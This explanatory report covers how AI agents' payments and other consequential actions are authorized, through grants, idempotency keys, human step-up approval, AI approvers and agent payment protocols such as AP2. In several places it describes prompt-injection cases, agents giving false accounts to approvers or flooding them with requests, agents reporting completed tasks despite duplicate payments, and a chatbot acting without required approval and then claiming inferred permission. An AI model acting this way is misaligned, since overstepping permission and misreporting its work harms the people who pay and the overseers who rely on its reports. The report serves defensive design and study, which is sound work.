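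### Decision, grant and redemption in EBL-Core

EBL-Core, a scheme by Wu and colleagues, separates the decision to allow an action from the grant to perform it. It also covers the moment an action takes effect. Its third step, redemption, is the attempt to use the grant. A new grant has the status "issued". It can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and can never return to "issued".

In the paper's worked example, a treasury department asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes sending 7,500. The organisation's root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires an approved recipient and a sufficient balance. A second policy, which can add conditions to the root policy but not remove any, lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires enough approvals. The transfer meets every condition, so the system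 records the decision and issues a grant that permits a transfer of exactly 7,500 to Alice.

When a grant is redeemed, the system checks everything again. It refuses if the recipient has changed to Bob or the approvals have expired. Otherwise, it makes the transfer and marks the grant as consumed in a single step.

This last requirement matters when several copies of a request arrive together. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a redemption raced against a revocation, and no transfer took place after a revocation. A unique number on each grant would not be enough to prevent it from being redeemed twice, because two servers could both accept the number unless they shared one record of whether it had been used. The tests used a single store in one computer's memory and a simulated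 transfer, so they confirm the logic but don't show how a real payment system would perform.

EBL-Core is stricter than commit-time authorization about what counts as a change. The recorded context in the example includes the account balance and the ledger version, so an unrelated payment from the same account could force a new decision. A company that makes many payments would have to choose carefully what context to record, or issue its grants one at a time.

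### When a payment request times out

A company cannot lock its bank's ledger and its own approval database together, so a lost connection can still leave the outcome of a payment unknown. The order may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the order may still be in a queue. The agent gets the same timeout in each case. Agenra and AID-Guard determine what happens to the authority, but the company still needs a way to decide whether to send the order again.

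Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and the simulation made one request in a task fail in a particular way. The six strongest models usually looked up whether the action had happened before trying again. Whether this worked depended on the fault:

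| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost. | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error. | 8% |
| It was delayed and succeeded later. | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice. | 74% |

These are failure rates after a fault, not estimates of how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary work.

Li also proves that checking the records before retrying cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose the agent waits five minutes, finds no payment to Alder and sends the order again. This is right if the first order was lost, but if it was only delayed by ten minutes, the agent pays Alder twice, for a total of €8,400. Until it resends, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. In general, a method that always finishes the job within time *T* when the first request is lost will make a duplicate whenever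 the delay is longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time new payments take to appear in the records.

Waiting longer before checking works only if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

### Idempotency keys

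An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. If the company sends the payment order for invoice 881 twice with the same key, the bank pays once and responds to the second request with the original result, regardless of which copy arrives first or how late the other is.

When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% for the four models tested. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "retry" to the end. When agents retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. Software outside the model should therefore create the key and reuse it for every attempt.

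*How* the software builds the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time:

*k* = hash(agent, action type, contents, time block).

If each time block lasted an hour, an order sent at 10:59 and repeated at 11:01 would have two different keys, and the bank could pay twice. Two separate but identical purchases within the same block would share a key, and the bank would pay only one. For a supplier's bill, the invoice number in the purchase record is a better basis for the key than the time.

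The same paper says that if a service does not accept keys, checking before each retry leaves only a small window for duplicates. Given Li's 56%, that window seems to be large when requests can be delayed. A common setting that automatically repeats failed requests up to three times, without telling the agent, reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Agents duplicated fewer actions on services where they had no way to look up past ones. On those services, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs, and 13% of runs had duplicates. On services with reliable records, 28% of runs had duplicates, because agents relied on records that did not yet include the delayed request. However, the simulated operator knew the true outcome, and a real operator might not.

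### Unknown is a separate outcome

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) describes a strict procedure for such cases. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets many internet standards. The draft has no official standing, and Schrock's company develops related software. Internet-Drafts last at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress", according to the notice on another draft, *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026).

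Under Schrock's procedure, the system uses up or reserves the authority before it sends anything. It then saves a record that it is about to send, so a crash cannot erase the evidence of the attempt. After sending, it classifies the result as executed, failed or indeterminate. A timeout counts as indeterminate, because "failed" requires reliable evidence that the payment did not happen. The system must then get an authenticated answer from the bank and match it to the original order. If the bank confirms that it made no payment, another attempt needs a new authorization.

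Li's results support a faster method of resending the order with the same key until the bank answers. This prevents duplicate payments if the bank honours keys reliably. But if the first order never arrived and the director suspends Alder before the second attempt, resending would make a single payment that is no longer authorized. The enforcement point should therefore check authority before every attempt and, if the authority has gone, only query the bank about earlier attempts.

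### What an audit record must hold

The company cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because in 90% of Li's runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The audit record must therefore come from the enforcement point and the executor.

Schrock's draft lists what a record of the decision should contain. For invoice 881, the main items would be:

- the exact payment as the enforcement point saw it, with an identifier for this attempt
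- who requested the payment and which component carried it out
- the versions of the policy and settings in force
- the evidence used, with its status at the time of the check
- the result of each check and the final decision.

Such a record shows why the system allowed the payment, but not that the bank made it. Wu and colleagues likewise distinguish a decision from proof that anyone used the resulting grant. The record therefore needs the grant's history, the idempotency key, the time of every attempt and the bank's confirmation as well. If the outcome is still unknown, it should be recorded as unknown, because someone who sees an entry marked "failed" might pay Alder again.

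### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that, in a model of the system, every change has a complete and current justification when it takes effect. The proofs do not cover the Python software that ran the experiments, and they depend on several assumptions about the rest of the system.

The services that issue claims must issue accurate ones and never reuse an identifier. If a faulty approval service attached version 8 to approval 3, both claims would cite the same justification and the check would accept them. When Santos-Grueiro made the source of current facts return false information, CommitGate's early check passed in all three test systems.

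The policy must also list every fact that matters. If it omits the supplier's bank account, the executor will allow a payment even after the account has changed. The choice of policy can also make the same design look better or worse. The developer of BSC-R, a competing system, rebuilt Santos-Grueiro's gate and reported that 44.5% of the rebuilt version's commits were invalid. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and executor. An independent test of both systems under one policy would be more informative than either claim.

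The component that carries out an action must check the action itself and then do exactly what it checked. Das gives the example of a phone whose secure chip approves a message to Alice, but whose operating system then changes the recipient. The chip's approval doesn't stop the message from going to someone else unless the component that sends it verifies the recipient.

Finally, every way of carrying out the action must pass through the check. Wu and colleagues leave ensuring this to whoever installs the system. Schrock would require a company to list every route that bypasses the check, including administrator tools, emergency access and direct database passwords.

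## When does a human approval protect an agent's action?

A payment to Alder Supplies may go to a thief even if the finance director approved it and never withdrew that approval. The agent may have written the description that the director read, or it may have been able to click "approve" itself. These weaknesses matter most in step-up approval, an extra confirmation that a system requires only for consequential actions, because a mistake there does the most harm.

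### Two conditions for a useful approval

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an approval protects an agent's action only if both someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that the executor carries out.

The first condition is that an attacker who can request an action cannot also approve it. This condition comes from multi-factor authentication, where a password and a one-time code count as two factors only if an attacker who steals one does not get the other. A customer who types both into the same fake website has, in effect, used one factor. An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" in its own chat has the same weakness, because anyone who can write in the chat can answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive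 reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

The second condition extends dynamic linking, which ties a bank customer's code to the amount and payee, to every argument of an agent's action. Kodathala and colleagues break the two conditions down into seven properties:

| Property | Requirement | For the €4,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval. | The agent cannot click "approve". |
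| Effect binding | The approval covers one exact operation. | It names the account, the amount and invoice 881. |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once. | A second payment needs a second approval. |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the approval screen from the action itself, apart from one box for the agent's unverified explanation. | The director sees the real account number. |
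| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the approver's device signed this operation. | An auditor can check the signature. |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission stays within the limits the approver signed. | "Allow similar payments" does not extend to another supplier. |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get approval through sheer volume of requests. | The director does not receive fifty requests in a row. |

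Many agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and pauses it for approval, lack several of these properties by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. In four of the eight they could test for effect binding, the action could change between approval and execution. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of requests in a run. They judged that no runtime produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A careful developer can close some of these gaps, so the audit describes the runtimes more than the products built with them.

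### From proposed payment to signature

Their reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), has a gateway that serves as the enforcement point and runs on a different computer from the agent. When the agent proposes the payment, the gateway rewrites it in a standard form, Δ, so that the same payment always looks the same to software. It then computes a digest, a short value that changes if any detail changes:

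*h* = H(Δ).

If company policy requires approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number. The director opens the approval page on a phone and sees a card that the gateway has built from Δ. To approve, the director uses a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the phone, to sign

*c* = H(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*).

Here *id* identifies the approval, *n* is a value the gateway uses only once, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission the director gives at the same time. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ. If the agent submits different arguments after the approval, the gateway rejects them because their digest does not match *h*.

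Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that in a model of ASU each approval works only once and only for the action the person approved. The second result depends on three assumptions. The approver must decide from the card and not from the agent's explanation. Only the holder of the phone may register its first passkey. The approval page must show the same payment that the phone signs, because the phone signs the digest without displaying the payment, so the approver could not see a mismatch.

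### The agent's summary and the trusted card

Suppose a forged invoice in Alder's name has led the agent to propose paying a stranger's account. The director could see either of these:

| Summary written by the agent | Card built from the proposed payment |
|---|---|
| Pay Alder Supplies €4,200 for invoice 881, as requested. | **Pay €4,200.00 to account ending 3357.** First payment to this account. Reference: "invoice 881". Agent's explanation (unverified): "Pay Alder Supplies for invoice 881, as requested." |

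Unlike the summary, the card gives the director a reason to refuse, although it doesn't show who owns the account. The gateway could also display the account in the supplier file so the director can compare the two.

Kodathala and colleagues measured the difference by having 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a boss, but the agent's proposed email had a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

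Across 23 bad requests, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the cards, and every model did better with the cards. The size of the gain is partly due to the choice of tests, because some descriptions gave an approver no sign of the problem.

The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, compared with none when they saw the descriptions. Most of these refusals were caused by the test's use of placeholders instead of message text. The models gave the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

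The study used simulated approvers and no people. Its results suggest that a card could fail if the approver trusts an explanation from the agent shown with it. When the agent gave a false account of its action on AgentDojo tasks, 54% of attacks succeeded if the approver saw a summary written by the agent. With the card, 3% succeeded against an approver that compared the card with the task. Against an approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate to 5%. The 15 language models did about equally well with and without the explanation. How people would do is unknown, so hiding the explanation by default, as ASU does, is a sensible precaution.

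### A second device and repeated requests

In tests, moving the approval to a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. Results were the same in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for reasons unrelated to the phone. But the tests did not include an attacker who controls the computer's display, which is the main threat a phone guards against. A company that worries about malware on the computer, or that needs to prove later who approved a payment, still has good reason to use a phone.

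ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. An agent that kept sending requests still got a bad one past the simulated human approver in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with every trial when there were no limits. The limits reduce the number of requests an agent can make, but an imperfect approver can still approve a bad one.

### How often people say yes

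Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands that people are right to accept, so these figures alone do not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, though they may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

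The August article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them.

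Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an AI model. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, since mistakes in the test environment would not damage their own projects. But with a refusal rate of 13.6%, people could be much more careful at work and still miss most dangerous commands.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with users' review of actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not tell users what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a setup script looks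 routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Similar problems appeared long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2010 to 2013 which found that few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, that people accepted consent boxes that looked familiar, and that how well browser warnings worked depended heavily on their design.

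Even users who want to make every decision themselves may not be able to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask very often or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but it still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request.

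### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People are more selective when prompts are few and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them.

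Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. They approved 88% of requests to phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for, but only 21% of requests to announce the trip publicly.

A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had referred to them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Detecting a doubtful action therefore gives limited protection if the person reviewing it is inclined to approve.

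A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. It saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. The comparison is not fully randomized because Yan recruited some participants for this group alone after the initial assignment.

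Yan counts every unrequested extra that a person approves as a failure of protection. That is too strict in some cases. Users who agree to buy $12 of travel insurance with their own money are entitled to change their minds about what to buy, but a clerk who approves an unrequested payment from the company's account may not have that right.

### Permitted steps and a forbidden result

A user who reads each approval prompt carefully can still miss harm that comes from several steps together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and to give the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice lines into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks normal,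 but sending the file breaks the user's restriction. An approval prompt built only from the final action would name the file and the auditor correctly without revealing the problem.

Their Cumulative Consent Ledger keeps a record of where each file's contents came from. If the agent creates a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the recorded origins L of all of them:

L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ).

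This is cautious because a file may inherit an origin even if it contains nothing from that source. Before the agent sends a file, a monitor compares the action and the file's origins with the user's restrictions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

The approval screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect. In this case, the effect is that the attachment, which comes from raw invoice lines, would go to the auditor. Reviewers can open the events behind that description. The screen does not show whether the action breaks the rule.

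Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
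| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of organising those facts around the result. After statistical adjustment, reviewers with the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than reviewers with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have no benefit over the log. Giving reviewers the instruction and the history had a larger effect, cutting approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 32.5%. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept reviewers more alert than they would be at work, where bad requests are rare.

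In a separate experiment without reviewers, the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases before execution. The agents were two small language models. Blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The drop in unauthorized effects is much larger than the ledger's estimated effect on reviewers, but it reflects automatic blocking rather than better human judgment.

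The gate depends on complete records. When the monitor received only part of the agent's activity, the completion rate for legitimate work fell to 76.7%, because the gate blocked cases it could not settle. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to people, with the gap in the records clearly marked. They also warn that a confident but wrong statement of the combined effect could mislead reviewers, though their study did not test this.

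### AI models as approvers

An AI model can check every action. In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over long sessions.

Auto mode uses a separate model, the classifier, to judge actions that fixed rules have not already allowed. According to Anthropic, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps most planted instructions away from the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick check, then reasons at length only about actions that fail it. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, this second stage reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it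 raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

An approver is most useful when it is unclear what the user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Yan cites AmPermBench, a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their permission when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

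Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against planted instructions, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. Willison, a software developer and blogger, would like more independent confirmation. The test also provides little evidence of how well the approver works, since the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode.

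As with human approvers, adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In the hidden-recipient test, all 15 models approved the agent's description, so asking a second or third vendor's model would not have changed the result. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) also notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own, which is a risk when one Claude model reviews another's actions.

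People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would add more if they checked something the model could not see, such as whether a supplier had confirmed a new bank account by phone.

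A model that approves actions needs authority from someone, however accurate it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund that is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. The refund looks identical in both cases, so a model cannot judge it without knowing whether the delegation is still active. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes a model that predicts what users would permit and asks them when it is unsure. Even a correct prediction counts as permission only if the user has agreed to let the model's predictions be used that way.

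The finance director could give a model that right within limits, for example by letting it release payments that already meet the terms of the grant. The model could then stop a suspicious payment but could not raise the €5,000 limit. Microsoft's published approval design, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, is stricter and does not count a language model's output as a human approval. A software vendor's default setting is a weak basis for delegating a company's authority. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in companies on the Team plan, someone with the authority to do so should decide whether to keep it.

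### When to ask and when to use a rule

A prompt is most useful when the decision depends on something that the system doesn't know and the approver can find out. If Alder's invoice matches an order and a delivery, and the payment is within the director's grant, asking again adds little. A first payment to a new account is different, because the director can have somebody call the supplier. For the accounts-payable agent, the company might divide actions like this:

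| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice with an order or prepare a draft | Allow |
| Pay a matched invoice to the account on file, within the grant | Allow |
| Pay an account for the first time or exceed a limit | Ask |
| Change its own limits or approval settings | Refuse |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, uses a similar division. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must always ask before submitting a computing job. They must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, since a change there could alter their own permissions.

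ASU's policy requires human approval for new recipients, large amounts and destructive actions. It also requires approval when a user's actions exceed a combined limit, by default five actions or $200 in ten minutes, so an agent can't avoid approval by dividing a large payment into small ones. Kodathala and colleagues warn against skipping an approval prompt just because the agent claims the user requested the action.

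Asking for approval less often can improve safety if the remaining prompts are the right ones. In a simulation where each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next, 35% of attacks succeeded when the system asked about every action, 62% when it asked about none, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the last policy used actions it allowed without asking. The ranking of the three policies depends on how quickly the researchers assumed people would tire, so the results do not identify the best policy for a real company.

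Some work can wait for a single approval at the end. In a test of *Aegis OS* (2026), which keeps a coding agent's changes in a private copy until someone approves them, approval prompts fell from 860 to 50 over 50 scripted tasks. At an assumed five seconds a prompt, that would save more than an hour. The method suits changes that people can inspect and discard together, but not payments that leave the company one by one. Each final prompt also covers more work, so the reviewer needs to see the combined effect and may need far longer than five seconds.

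Letting people create new rules from an approval prompt is risky. ASU lets an approver tick "allow similar" to permit later actions without being asked again. In the simulation, this cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 20% to zero for an approver who usually noticed problems. For a careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one bad decision also permitted later actions. A company can avoid this by letting people approve only a single payment at the prompt and requiring the director to change the grant separately.

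Rules also depend on classifying the tools correctly. When Yan used a language model to classify tools by their consequences, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. For tools that can move money or delete data, someone should check the classification before the company relies on it.

When the system does ask, it should ask someone entitled to approve the action, who may not be the clerk who started the agent.

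## How are AI agents authorized to spend money?

The finance director can approve a payment on a trusted screen, but an online shop cannot see that approval. If the company lets its agent buy office supplies with a company card, the shop receives an order from a program and has to decide whether the cardholder agreed to it. Google, the card networks and OpenAI have published schemes for handling such orders. The laws that determine who pays when a purchase goes wrong predate AI agents, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to purchases that agents make.

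### Checkout without a person

Card and bank rules mostly assume that the payer is present at the time of payment. PayPal notes that authentication, authorization and accountability all depend on the user's presence at checkout. But a person may instruct an agent on Monday to make a purchase on Thursday, without knowing the shop or the price. Shops also block many automated visitors because criminals use bots to test stolen cards, so they can mistake a legitimate agent for an attacker.

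Strong customer authentication rules in the EU and UK are hard to apply when an agent makes the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the check should verify the customer's identity or the agent's delegated authority. The check must also make the payer aware of the amount and payee, which a customer who isn't present for the purchase may not know yet. The article suggests that the customer could authenticate once and let the agent use a resulting token, or could add the shop to a list of trusted payees. Whether either is enough depends on how the provider obtains consent.

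People already give standing permission to pay through direct debits, and GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) predicts that they will delegate recurring bills to agents before one-off purchases. GoCardless sells direct debit services, but the prediction is reasonable because a direct debit names one payee, whereas a shopping agent may choose both the shop and the goods.

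### AP2's two mandates

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and American Express. The first version covered card payments made with the user present. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, and released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent. Version 0.2 also replaced the original "intent" and "cart" mandates, which means many older descriptions of AP2 are out of date.

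A mandate in AP2 is a grant recorded as signed data. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account. It goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment and therefore does not need to receive the list of items.

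Either mandate can be closed, authorizing one specific purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

Before the agent can pay, the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price. If *C* is this signed checkout, both closed mandates contain the same value,

*t* = H(*C*),

where H is a hash function. If the agent or an attacker attaches the payment mandate to another basket, the values no longer match. AP2 thus extends dynamic linking, which covers only the amount and payee, to the goods themselves.

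The user approves a mandate on a "trusted surface", an interface such as a wallet app that doesn't use a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The surface displays the mandate, asks for confirmation such as a fingerprint, and signs the mandate with the user's key.

AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after asking the user. This is simpler to set up, but merchants and banks must then trust the provider's claim that the user agreed. The provider must also keep the key where the agent cannot use it.

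### A $150 purchase with the buyer present

In one of AP2's examples, a buyer wants a $150.00 adult Holland Lop rabbit from a shop called Generic Merchant. The agent assembles the basket, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then drafts two closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which shows the buyer the merchant, the rabbit and the total. After the buyer approves, the trusted surface signs both mandates.

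The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with the current basket, and starts the payment. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. Finally, the merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the agent changed the price to $250 after the approval, the signature would no longer match. The mandates in this example have no expiry time, which AP2 makes optional. Adding one of, say, ten minutes would be safer. Otherwise, the agent might complete a stalled purchase after the buyer had found a rabbit elsewhere.

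### A $199 purchase under standing instructions

AP2's other example is the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The buyer approves open mandates that allow one pair in women's size 9, from Demo Merchant, for at most $200. In this example, the agent's provider signs the mandates with its own key, and the buyer then leaves. The mandates expire after one hour and contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them.

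The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199.00 and then a closed checkout mandate, both with its own key. It sends them with the open mandates as evidence of its authority. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee against the buyer's limits, and would have to refuse a payment of $205. The merchant checks the item and the quantity. If it cannot tell whether the purchase meets the conditions, it can ask for the buyer to approve it directly.

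AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists further limits, including payment dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. As with the weekly limit on the accounts-payable agent, a budget works only if somebody keeps a running total. The specification defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as "100.50".

AP2's protection against double spending is weaker than its other checks. The agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and card networks may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If an attacker controlled the agent's signing software and no other party tracked earlier purchases, two purchases of $199 could each pass the $200 limit. The credential provider is better placed to prevent this because it sees both requests.

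AP2 also does not define a common procedure for revoking a mandate. It recommends short expiry times and an interface where users can manage active mandates. But cancelling a task in the agent's app does not necessarily notify the credential provider, which may continue to accept the mandate until it expires.

### What a signed mandate proves

In a dispute, the merchant, the credential provider and others can produce the mandates and receipts. Valid signatures show that the holder of the user's key approved certain limits and that the purchase was within them. These records are much better evidence than an agent's chat history, especially if the merchant charged too much or sent the wrong item.

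A mandate does not show that the agent chose well. If a malicious web page leads the agent to buy the worst product the mandate allows, every check still passes. AP2's documentation treats this as an accepted risk, and the mandate's limits are meant to cap the loss.

A signature also does not show that the user understood the limits. The agent drafts the mandate from its conversation with the user, and AP2 does not regulate how. If a buyer asks for waterproof shoes under $200, the agent lists a model that isn't waterproof, and the buyer approves without noticing, the mandate is valid. Tests of approval screens have found that people often approve requests they would have refused on closer reading.

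If the agent's provider signed instead of the user, as in the sneaker example, the evidence is even weaker. It proves only that the provider reported the user's consent, and the provider may be a party to the dispute.

### Card networks, OpenAI and Stripe

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, gives an agent a token that replaces the card number and is tied to that agent. Mastercard later developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what the user authorized. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how participants communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence that issuers, networks and merchants can check independently. Verifiable Intent also works without AP2.

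Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps shops tell approved agents from other bots. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature against a key registered with Visa. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous comparison of these schemes, notes that Visa's protocol authenticates the agent, while AP2 is meant to convey what the user authorized.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. After the user confirms an order, a payment provider issues a token for that purchase, and the merchant uses the token to collect the money.

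The table describes the Visa and OpenAI schemes as first published:

| Scheme | What the agent holds | Who can verify it | Limits | How the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates and, for purchases without the user, its own key | Merchant, credential provider and payment processor | Merchant, items, amount, dates, number of payments and budget | Expiry, with no common revocation procedure |
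| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | A card token and a signed record of the user's instructions | Merchant, network and card issuer | Conditions the user approved | The issuer or network can suspend the token |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A registered signing key | Merchant | One website and a few minutes, with spending limits set separately on the card credential | Visa can remove the key |
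| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token for one order | Payment provider, while the merchant gets no statement signed by the user | One merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Expiry or revocation of the token |

### Specifications and live payments

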